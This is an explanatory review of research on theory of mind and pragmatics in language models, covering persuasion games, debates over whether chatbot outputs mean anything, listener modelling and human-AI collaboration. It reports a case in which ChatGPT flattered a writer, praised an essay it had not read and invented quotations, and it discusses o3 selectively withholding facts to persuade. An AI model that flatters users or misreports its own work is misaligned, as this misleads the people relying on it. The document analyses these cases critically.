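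| What the players had | Highest level | Followed the standard strategy | Hands with an opponent-based bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notes and advice** | 3.0 | 67% | 18.2% |
| **Notes only** | 2.8 | 68% | 11.6% |
| **Advice only** | 0 | 79% | 0% |
| **Neither** | 0 | 78% | 0% |

Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this behaviour to emerge. But they graded the players' notes and didn't let players without memory write any, so those players would have scored zero however carefully they thought about their opponents. The zeros for opponent-based bluffs may have the same cause, because such a bluff looks like any other unless the player records the reason for it. The notes were at least partly prompted, since the instructions for players without advice told them to track their opponents. Lin and Hou also report that individual players often reached level 5, which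 is puzzling because the highest average in their table is 3.0.

Players with notes departed from the standard strategy more often than players without them. After labelling an opponent, they also changed their play about twice as much as players without notes did at arbitrary points, but this difference was not statistically significant in the main test. A more serious problem is that only 55.4% of 56 labels described the opponent's behaviour correctly, which is not clearly better than guessing. Players did tend to give stronger labels to more unusual opponents.

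The notes therefore seem to have affected play, but there is little evidence that they did so by describing opponents accurately. All the players were copies of one model, so they may have had few lasting differences to discover. Because everyone at a table had the same advantages, the experiment could not show whether keeping notes helps a player win.

### Persuasion without a model of the target

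*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper et al., 2026) presents a game designed so that success should depend on understanding the listener. A persuader wants a target to choose proposal A over B and C. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them and initially prefers C. Learning two of the missing facts would move the target to A, but learning all four would move it to B, so the persuader has to reveal some facts and withhold others.

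In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal for its assigned values, given what it knew. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Random disclosure rarely works on such a target. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. If a persuader picks *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of success is

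$$P=\frac{7^n-2\times6^n+5^n}{9^n}$$

There are 9<sup>n</sup> equally likely sequences of picks, and 7<sup>n</sup> of them avoid both harmful facts. Subtracting 6<sup>n</sup> twice removes the sequences that miss either necessary fact, and adding 5<sup>n</sup> corrects for those that miss both, which were subtracted twice. Dividing by 9<sup>n</sup> gives the probability of picking both necessary facts and no harmful ones, which peaks at about 7.5% when *n* is 6.

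The persuader could see the target's knowledge and values in half the games and had to ask about them in the other half. Two further experiments replaced the program with people, who first played a role with assigned values and then acted on their own. The table compares human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | People succeeded | o3 succeeded |
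|---|---|---|---|
| **Program** | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| | Shown | 22% | 65% |
| **People with assigned values** | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| | Shown | 35% | 66% |
| **People with their own values** | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| | Shown | 54% | 94% |

o3 did no better than chance when the program's knowledge and values were hidden. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). Yet it persuaded human targets at least as well as people did. Its lead was statistically significant only when the targets' knowledge and values were shown, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. In both experiments with human targets, the researchers had to discard many games because the target's first choice didn't match their recorded values.

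Moore and colleagues worked out how the program would have responded to the facts raised in the games with human targets. When o3 could not see the assigned values, it persuaded 51% of people, but the same facts would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. People seem to have been easier to persuade for several reasons. They volunteered what they knew and wanted, so o3 succeeded while asking less than one question every two games. When two proposals looked equally good, they could choose the persuader's, whereas the program always kept its first choice. Rhetoric could also sway them, and those acting on their own values could change their minds about what mattered.

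Successful persuasion is evidence that the persuader has a model of the listener only if persuaders without one usually fail. They do usually fail when the target is the program, but a persuader can win over many people with arguments that work on almost anyone, or by supplying plenty of information. Human persuaders seem to have relied on such methods too, since they asked far fewer questions when the target was a person than when it was the program.

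o3's failure against the program is also weaker evidence than it seems. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on learned associations, while people understand beliefs as causes of behaviour. But when o3 could see the target's knowledge and values, it chose the right facts 65% of the time, about three times as often as people did. It could evidently use information about a listener, and may have failed in the other games because it did not plan how to get it. As Moore and colleagues acknowledge, the results cannot separate a missing model of other minds from poor planning or from difficulty with an unusually unhelpful partner. They do establish that a developer cannot take a low score on a theory-of-mind test as a sign that a model will be unpersuasive.

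## Does a machine that models its listener mean what it says?

A message can persuade people even if its sender knows little about them. Some philosophers argue that a language model's messages don't mean anything at all, however useful or persuasive they are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach this conclusion from two premises:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had the right kinds of intentions.
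2. Language models don't have such intentions.

If both are true, a chatbot that produces "A bat is a mammal" has not said anything true or false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a chatbot means anything by its words, and also that its sentences have their ordinary English meanings. Many people would accept the first claim but not the second.

### Why words might need intentions

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat her words are about, even when her listeners have good reason to interpret them differently. Intentions also seem to determine what pronouns refer to. In "Sita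 saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman.

These examples don't cover words with only one meaning, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument. Sounds and marks get their meanings only from conventions, which differ between communities. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, and only the speaker's intention can determine which conventions apply. But Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car among Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand. To use a word with its conventional meaning, a speaker therefore needs some idea of how listeners will interpret it, which is a simple listener model.

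Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their second premise on how language models work. A model converts text into numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the text is about. They also argue that nothing in the network marks its data as language, since the same type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans. Finally, training rewards the model for predicting tokens. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers where the F train goes and wants to help. A model calculates which tokens are likely to come next and picks among them partly at random, so it may give an incompatible answer if asked again.

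### Can convention do the work?

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, but argue that words keep their conventional meanings without them. For instance, someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may accidentally say "rats". Her statement is false rather than meaningless, and it would lose her a point in a quiz. In another example, a doctor means to remind his child about a test at 4pm but accidentally sends the message to a nurse, who then tests a patient. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed his instructions.

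These examples show that words can mean something their speaker didn't intend. But the speakers had other intentions, such as speaking English, so this doesn't show that a system with no intentions could produce meaningful words. Stone and Stojnić compare such a system to a chess program, whose moves count as chess although it doesn't intend to follow the rules. In their view, a system produces a word if it selects that word from a vocabulary it has acquired, directly or indirectly, from people who used it. A chatbot that names the capital of Spain therefore produces a word, while a wave that leaves the shape of "Spain" in the sand does not.

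An example from the philosopher Saul Kripke challenges this account. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor, and Kripke thought this was because the speaker's intention had changed. Stone and Stojnić reply that the owner has coined a new word with the same spelling. That is why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor in its first half and the aardvark in its second.

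They also argue that the structure of a conversation, rather than the speaker's intention, determines what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him," "him" is Phil if the poke was a response to the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence compares what Phil and Liz did. Each structure fixes the reference, but something still has to determine which structure the speaker produced. In a language model, that would have to be something in its internal processing.

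Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that Grice could be right about how conventions begin even if people don't need the same intentions to follow them later. He offers two theories of how this might work. The first adapts the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers can meet or observe the thing named, while consumers rely on information passed on by others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. Evans thought that consumers must intend to take part in the practice of using a name, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

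The other theory comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that a word has a function because its past effects on listeners explain why people keep using it. A language model has learned from a vast record of those uses, so the word's function helps explain why the model produces it. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand has no such connection to the words. Grindrod also excludes a simple program that chooses each word based only on the one before, because such a program captures too little of why people use words. This is a difference of degree, so it is unclear how much a system would have to capture before its words had meaning.

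Hattiangadi and Schoubye's best reply is to imagine people who write the same texts as English speakers but mean something completely different by them. A model trained on those people's texts would learn the same weights and give the same answers as a model trained on English speakers' texts, so its outputs don't depend on what the words mean. Someone who thinks history determines meaning can accept this and still say the two models' words mean different things, just as two identical coins can belong to different currencies.

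### Could a model have something like an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require speakers to think consciously about conventions. Sita's intention can consist simply in a thought about the animal, rather than the sports equipment, causing her to say "bat". This makes their first premise more plausible but their second harder to defend, because a language model might have internal states that cause its words in the same way.

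Part of Stone and Stojnić's case for the second premise is weak. Although "bat" starts with the same number each time, later stages of the network adjust its representation to fit the surrounding words. They give the example of "racket", which a model learns to represent differently near "tennis" and near "din", and cite evidence that models separate word senses this way. A model can therefore have a state that distinguishes the animal from the sports equipment and affects what it writes next, though this doesn't settle whether the state is *about* animals.

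Stone and Stojnić have other reasons to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. Developers train chatbots to produce text that a scoring system rates highly, and the scores reflect what human raters preferred rather than what the current user believes. A chatbot might say "Yes" only because raters like agreement. Intending something also involves a commitment that limits one's later choices, and it is not clear that choosing the highest-scoring text does. These reasons don't prove that chatbots lack communicative intentions, because how a system was trained doesn't settle what it has learned to compute.

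Other philosophers are more willing to attribute meaning to language models. Stone and Stojnić describe the "Whole Hog Thesis" of Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that this does not explain what its communicative intentions would be. Grindrod discusses a more cautious proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who argue that a model's states can be about the world if training selects them for getting facts right, as it may when raters reward true answers. Grindrod thinks it odd for such a small part of training to determine whether a model's states are meaningful. His objection weakens as that part of training grows.

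### A program, a language model and a parrot

According to Grice, a speaker who means something intends the audience to believe it, to recognise this intention, and to believe it because they recognise the intention. Asking whether a machine has these three intentions is a more precise test than asking whether it has intentions in general.

In the earlier game with the blue sphere, the red sphere and the blue cone, a program that computes the RSA equations for S1 exactly has a counterpart of the first intention, since it chooses words for their effect on a listener's beliefs. It has no counterpart of the other two, because the literal listener in its model interprets words without modeling the speaker's reasons for using them.

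S2 comes closer to meaning what it says, because it relies on its listener to infer the intended object from its choice of word. But its utility depends only on whether the listener picks the right object, so the listener's recognition of its aim matters only as a means to that.

The program also has no connection to spheres and cones except through its programmer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly argue that an electrical circuit can follow the logical rules for "and" although its ones and zeros stand for high and low voltage. Likewise, someone could relabel the program's three objects as train routes without changing the numbers. The programmer's intentions can supply the missing meaning, just as the people who design a bank's form letter give meaning to the copies that a computer fills in.

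Suppose a language model has learned to choose the same words as the program, with the same probabilities. Its designers never decided what "cone" should convey, so their intentions can't supply the meaning as directly. The matching behaviour also doesn't show that the model reasons like the program. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how the same function can be computed in different ways with 2*x*², where one can square *x* and double the result, or double *x* and multiply by *x*. The model may predict what the listener will believe, in which case it has a counterpart of at least the first intention. Or it may have learned which words usually appear in such situations, in which case it might have no counterpart of any of the intentions.

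In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) argues that RSA suits language models better than Grice's theory because RSA describes communication in terms of probability and optimisation, whereas Grice's theory assumes human rationality. RSA may well be better at describing what models do, but that doesn't settle whether they have intentions.

A parrot that has learned to say "Nero played while Rome burned" doesn't intend anyone to believe anything about Nero. A parrot that says "cracker" to get a cracker is a better candidate for meaning what it says, since for requests Grice's first intention is that the audience should do something. But it presumably doesn't care whether its owner recognises its aim, as long as it gets the cracker. Unlike the RSA program, this parrot has a real desire, though it may lack the program's model of a listener.

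| | Wants to affect the audience | Wants them to recognise this aim | Relies on that recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RSA program, S1** | Has a counterpart | No | No |
| **RSA program, S2** | Has a counterpart | Only as a means | Has a counterpart |
| **Language model with the same behaviour** | Depends on how it chooses words | Depends on how it chooses words | Depends on how it chooses words |
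| **Parrot asking for a cracker** | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |

Stone and Stojnić don't require any of these intentions for words to be meaningful. They would accept that even a mindless program that stitches together passages written by people produces meaningful words, so they should accept the same of the RSA program and the language model. The parrot's "cracker" probably wouldn't count as meaningful on their view, because the parrot repeats a sound without selecting a word from a vocabulary. It may count on Millikan's theory, since the parrot says "cracker" because of how people respond to the word.

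### Does Grice ask too much of people?

A common objection to Grice is that even people don't meet his conditions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, children communicate flexibly soon after their first birthday, but they don't clearly understand false beliefs until they are at least three and a half. Deaf children with hearing parents often learn words for mental states late, and are late to reason about other people's minds. Once they learn the words, they improve even on tasks that involve little language. Language may therefore help people reason about minds, rather than depending on that ability from the start. If toddlers can mean things before they can pass false-belief tests, a machine's failure on similar tests doesn't show that it means nothing.

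The evidence is disputed. Some psychologists think that infants are sensitive to other people's mental states before they can talk, and that their early communication involves the kind of reasoning Grice described.

Grice replied that he was explaining why communication is rational, not describing what goes through people's minds. Bart Geurts and Paula Rubio-Fernández later defended him much as Scontras and colleagues defend RSA, by arguing that his theory describes what listeners work out, not the steps they take. This defence works well for his account of implicature, which a toddler could satisfy without going through the steps. It works less well for speaker meaning, which Grice defined by what the speaker actually intends. The defence applies to machines as much as to toddlers, because if only the result matters, a language model that produces and interprets the same messages as people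 also fits the theory.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory reduces Grice's three intentions to two. The speaker must intend to make something evident to the audience, and must intend this intention to be evident too. The audience's belief no longer has to depend on the speaker's intention, so openly showing someone a photograph can count as communicating. But speakers and listeners still have to reason about each other's minds, so the problem of young children remains. The change helps S2 very little, because the speaker must still want its aim to be recognised.

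Millikan's alternative does more to avoid the problem. On her account, a listener who hears "It's raining" normally comes to believe that it is raining, without thinking about the speaker's intentions. People reason about intentions only when they interrupt or exploit this automatic process. The philosopher Pierre Jacob (2015), in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, accepts that her theory helps explain why languages survive, but argues that we still need an account of how listeners understand them. He stresses that understanding a claim is different from accepting it, since a listener may understand a speaker perfectly and still suspect a lie. Millikan's account seems more plausible for simple remarks about the weather, and Grice's for cases such as the teacher's faint praise, where the listener has to ask why the speaker said so little.

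### What a listener may still infer

People can learn from a chatbot even if it means nothing by its words. Suppose a reader asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, since otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz" meaning, because the reader interprets the words as if a competent speaker had produced them. They accept that the reader can gain knowledge this way, but deny that it is testimony, because nobody has told the reader anything. If so, the reader trusts the chatbot more as one trusts a thermometer than as one trusts a person.

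The same is true of implicatures. Suppose a coding assistant reports that "some of the tests passed", and the user infers that some failed. The user could assume that a human colleague would have said "all" if she could. With a machine, the inference only requires that "some" and "all" reliably go with different results. If half of all runs pass completely, and the assistant says "some" after 90% of the partly successful runs and 10% of the fully successful ones, the user should be 90% sure that a test failed, whether or not the assistant meant to convey it.

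We can also criticise what a chatbot says without deciding what it means. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025, in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT said it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would", praised one it had not opened as "stunning", and later quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call these statements false only if they have meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the statements are false on their most natural interpretation. This wording is more awkward but would warn users just as well.

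ChatGPT flattered Guinzburg and also kept offering unrequested help, such as writing the letter to the agent. Stone and Stojnić see both as ways to keep people using the product. They think truth isn't enough to make a chatbot's language acceptable, and that such flattery would be manipulative even if the praise were true. This criticism doesn't depend on the chatbot having intentions either, because it concerns the product's design and its effects on users.

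Other conclusions do depend on what is going on inside the speaker. ChatGPT misled Guinzburg either way, but it lied only if it had some grasp of the truth and said something else. A sincere promise requires an intention to keep it. Taking someone's word for something, as the driver did with the passer-by, requires a speaker who intends to be believed. A chatbot without intentions can still be reliable, but its users have to judge its reliability from its record or other evidence.

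People can do some things with words just by saying the right ones in the right circumstances, whatever they intend. A poker player who says "check" has checked, even if she meant to bet. An AI agent could accept an offer in the same way if certain words counted as acceptance under the rules, whether or not it meant anything by them.

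## Does modelling the listener help people and AI systems understand each other?

Even a reliable AI system is hard to work with if it misreads requests or speaks up at the wrong moment. Modelling the person might help the AI as both a listener and a speaker. When it receives an instruction, it can consider why the person chose those words, and when it reports something, it can predict what the person will notice and understand.

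### Treating an instruction as evidence

In a blog post, *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020), John Wentworth proposed that an AI should start by assuming that people choose their words to communicate. He called this assumption a communication prior. In his example, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to learn which. She can say only "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe".

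Bob first takes the message *m* literally, which gives each object *X* a probability *P*<sub>0</sub>. He then repeatedly updates on the assumption that Alice chose the best message:

$$P_{k+1}(X\mid m)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P\big(m \text{ maximises } P_k(X\mid m)\,\big|\,X\big)\,P_0(X\mid m)$$

The middle term is 1 if no other message would have made Bob more confident of *X*, and 0 otherwise. *Z* scales the results so that they add up to 1.

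| Message | Taken literally | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| **"My object is round"** | Circle | Circle |
| **"My object is red"** | Triangle 0.50, circle 0.50 | Triangle |
| **"This is not a pipe"** | 0.33 each | Square |

If Alice had the circle, she would say "round", so "red" must mean the triangle. "Not a pipe" must mean the square, since she has a better message for each of the others. A second update changes nothing. This is close to iterated best response, described earlier. Wentworth acknowledges that many codes would work, as with other equilibrium methods, and that starting from literal meanings selects this one.

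Wentworth's larger aim was to get AI systems to do what people mean rather than what they say. An AI could treat even its own source code as a message from its programmers, and correct a bug by working out what they intended. If its code and its model of people started out close enough to right, this reasoning would correct the remaining errors. Wentworth calls the set of good enough starting points a "basin of convergence". He does not estimate how large this basin is, and says the idea solves "basically none of the core problems" of alignment. The AI would still need a good model of how people choose words, and nobody knows how to specify what it means to refer to human values.

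In the discussion below the post, one commenter pointed out that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI already used similar methods. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows, and the robot infers it from what the person does. Another participant replied that Wentworth's version makes fewer assumptions about what human values look like but doesn't solve the hard part, which is ensuring that a model of irrational people leads to the right conclusions about what they want. One drawback raised in the discussion is that an AI allowed to reinterpret everything has no fixed assumptions to fall back on if it starts outside the basin.

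### When the model of the person is wrong

Suppose Alice picks at random among the true messages. When she says "red", she means the circle 40% of the time, but Bob gives it a probability of zero. If Bob took her words literally, he would give it 50% and have a reason to ask which object she meant.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this kind of mistake is worse than the opposite one. They compared a person who simply pursues her own goal (*H*<sub>0</sub>) with one who acts so as to teach a robot what the goal is (*H*<sub>1</sub>). The literal robot, *R*<sub>0</sub>, responds as well as possible to the first person, and the pragmatic robot, *R*<sub>1</sub>, to the second. If *U* is the payoff they share, then

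$$U(H_0,R_1)\ \le\ U(H_0,R_0)\ \le\ U(H_1,R_0)\ \le\ U(H_1,R_1)$$

The first inequality holds because *R*<sub>0</sub> is the best response to *H*<sub>0</sub>, and the third because *R*<sub>1</sub> is the best response to *H*<sub>1</sub>. The second holds because a person who teaches the literal robot does at least as well with it as one who doesn't. A literal robot with a teaching person therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a person who isn't teaching.

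For example, a robot watches someone walk on the pavement and has to decide whether walking on the grass is allowed. Before watching, it considers both possibilities equally likely. When the grass is allowed, a person who is not teaching walks on it half the time. A literal robot assumes the person is not teaching, so it now gives "allowed" a probability of 1/3. A pragmatic robot assumes the person is teaching and would always have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so it concludes that walking on the grass is forbidden. If the person was not teaching, that conclusion is wrong a third of the time.

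Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on data from 60 people who had moved around a grid with three colours of tile, any of which might lose them points. Half of them played only for their own score. The other half knew that a learner would watch them, and earned a bonus for the learner's score. The pragmatic robot did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were, as the proof predicts. But even when people were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot was no better than the literal one at identifying which colours lost points.

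The proof does not cover this last result, because it assumes that the pragmatic robot has an accurate model of teachers. Milli and Dragan suggest that real people vary in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person made no difference. They also found that a model that predicts people's actions better can lead to worse conclusions about their goals. Naszádi and colleagues' simpler speaker, described earlier, also did better than the one that assumed more of its listener.

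Language models have trouble with literal speakers too. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed building instructions, some of which left out details. Without being shown any examples, all the models filled in the missing details from context. With a speaker called Literal Lisa, for whom such guesses were often wrong, they kept leaning towards the plausible interpretation and acted more erratically. But they also rated themselves less certain, which an agent could use as a signal to ask for clarification.

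### Acting on incomplete requests

*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tests whether language models can work out what someone needs from an incomplete or ambiguous request. In its grid world, a simulated person wants one of several gems, and the agent helps by fetching keys and unlocking doors. In one scenario, the person walks towards a blue key and says, "Can you go get the red key?" There are two red keys, one behind a locked blue door. The agent should infer that the person plans to open both a blue door and a red one, and bring the red key it can reach.

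Eight of the 20 scenarios had clear requests, six had incomplete ones and six had ambiguous ones. Each model had two prompts. The basic prompt explained the game and included two worked scenarios, nearly the same information that 52 students received. The fuller prompt had extra rules, including one to apply theory of mind, and seven worked examples of the reasoning. The table shows how often each agent identified the person's goal and how often it put all the steps of the plan in the right order.

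| | Prompt | Right goal | Right plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | Basic | 50% | 25% |
| | Fuller | 85% | 75% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | Basic | 60% | 55% |
| | Fuller | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemma-3-27B** | Basic | 5% | 5% |
| | Fuller | 30% | 30% |
| **People** | | 80% | 71% |

Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can match people, but the models did so only with a fuller prompt that gave them more help than people had. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o did significantly worse than people. People found the scenario with two red keys hardest, and only 56% identified the goal. Both models solved it with the fuller prompt. Because that prompt added examples and rules together, the experiment cannot show whether the models improved by modelling the person or by copying a method for solving the puzzles.

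The models also labelled clear requests as unclear. Judging from Saad and colleagues' accuracy figures, GPT-4o mislabelled all eight clear requests with the basic prompt and five with the fuller prompt. If an agent asked a question every time it labelled a request unclear, its needless questions would soon become tiresome.

*Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (2025), by the same researchers, had already tested an agent that asks questions. The agent, built on GPT-4, filled in missing details itself but asked for clarification if a request was ambiguous, irrelevant or impossible. For example, if someone wanted a green key and there wasn't one, it would offer the red or yellow key instead. One version also had to say which of Grice's maxims, if any, the request broke. That version got 95% of the actions right over 55 requests, compared with 75% for the version without the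 maxims, and its replies were little more than half as long. Both versions were told to consider the person's mental state, so the improvement came from the maxims and the examples that used them. The size of the gain is less certain because one of the researchers graded all the answers.

Knowing what the person wants may not be enough if the agent does not know its surroundings. According to *ACCORD* (2026), agents given incomplete requests often rely on assumptions from their training instead of checking. An agent could understand why someone asked for "the report" and still send the wrong file because it didn't look in the folder.

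### Choosing what to tell a person, and when

An AI that informs a person has to allow for the time the person needs to take in each message. *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for someone overseeing four drones, each with six properties such as altitude and battery level. Over seven time steps, two to four of these properties become dangerous. The assistant cannot send a message while another is playing. "Drone 1 battery" is precise but takes three steps. "Battery" takes two but could refer to any of the drones, and a beep takes one but could refer to anything.

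The assistant uses an RSA listener to predict which property the user will think a message is about, given what the user already expects. In simplified notation, the user's belief changes by

$$b_t=a_t+(1-a_t)\,b_{t-1}$$

Here *b* is the probability the user gives to a property's true value, and *a* is how much attention the message draws to that property. Suppose drone 1's battery is low and the user gives this a probability of 0.20. If the user has no idea which drone "Battery" refers to, *a* is 0.25 and the belief rises only to 0.40. A user who was already watching drone 1 might have an *a* of 0.70, and the belief would rise to 0.76. The short message therefore works better for the second user.

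At each step, the assistant's score is the sum of *b* over all the properties that are currently dangerous. The assistant compares every possible sequence of messages over the seven steps and picks the one with the highest total score, rather than choosing the best message at each step. In one trial, drone 1's battery became dangerous at the first step, followed by drone 2's rotor, altitude and distance from a no-fly zone. The user was more aware of the battery and altitude problems than of the other two.

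| Assistant | Messages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses one message at a time for a generic user** | "Drone 1 battery", "Drone 2 altitude", beep | 13.74 |
| **Plans ahead for this user** | "Battery", "Drone 2 rotor", "Altitude" | 19.08 |

The second assistant spent less time on the problems the user partly expected and used the time saved for the rotor. In other trials, it warned of a problem before the problem became dangerous, which left more time for later alerts.

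Across 800 simulated trials, the full method scored higher than three simpler ones, which lacked planning, knowledge of the user or both. Each ability helped by itself, and the two helped slightly more together. The advantage was greatest when there were many problems or they came close together. Das and colleagues did not test the method on people. The simulated users changed their beliefs by the same equations that the planner used, and the planner was given both their initial awareness and everything that would happen to the drones. Because it also searched all the sequences for the highest score, it was very unlikely to lose to the simpler methods. The trials are therefore better evidence of when planning matters than of whether it would help a real operator.

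A real assistant would have to find out what the user knows. Das and colleagues suggest tracking the user's eyes, but a chatbot has only the conversation as evidence. *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) argues that the design of current language models may limit how well they keep track of common ground. One reason is that a long conversation can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once.

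Ratings from human judges provide some evidence that predicting a listener's reactions improves wording. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a system by Liu and colleagues that suggests what a user should say in a given situation. The system simulates how the listener would react to each option before recommending one, and judges rated its suggestions above those of simpler versions.

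### Sharing a kitchen

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when a person and an AI form models of each other while working together. Each participant ran a simulated kitchen with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, and the pair scored points by serving burgers on time. Of the agent's two versions, only one regularly wrote itself notes about the person's habits and plans, such as a preference for urgent orders, and used them to choose its actions and messages.

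The 68 people in the final sample each played three games with each version, without knowing how the two differed. They were in four groups, depending on who could send messages. The table shows the average of each person's best score and how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the agent understood them.

| Who could send messages | Score with notes | Score without | Felt understood with notes | Felt understood without |
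|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 165.0 | 163.8 | 3.94 | 3.75 |
| **Person only** | 168.5 | 175.6 | 3.59 | 4.00 |
| **Agent only** | 169.7 | 168.5 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| **Neither** | 180.8 | 177.2 | 3.83 | 3.44 |

The notes made no significant difference to the scores. In an earlier check with a simple program as the partner, the agent averaged 136 points with notes and 115.5 without, but each average came from only ten games, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

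Zhang and colleagues report that people in every group felt better understood by the agent with notes, by about a third of a standard deviation overall. The ratings in their appendix, which are the ones in the table, show the opposite for the group in which only the person could send messages. Averaged over everyone, these ratings rise only from 3.66 to 3.74. If that group's two figures were swapped by mistake, the increase would be 0.28, which is closer to the reported effect. The benefit is therefore small at best. Zhang and colleagues also say that most people noticed a difference between the two agents but could not correctly tell which one understood people better.

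People said they felt understood when the agent took on tasks that complemented theirs. They paid little attention to its messages. Most of those who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, because clicking the preset message buttons took time away from cooking. The pairs that could not exchange messages scored highest. Both players could see the whole kitchen, so the agent could often respond to what the person was doing without working out what they believed, much as partners with enough common ground can stop modelling each other. Participants also complained about mistakes that had nothing to do with the agent's partner, such as not always serving the most urgent orders first.
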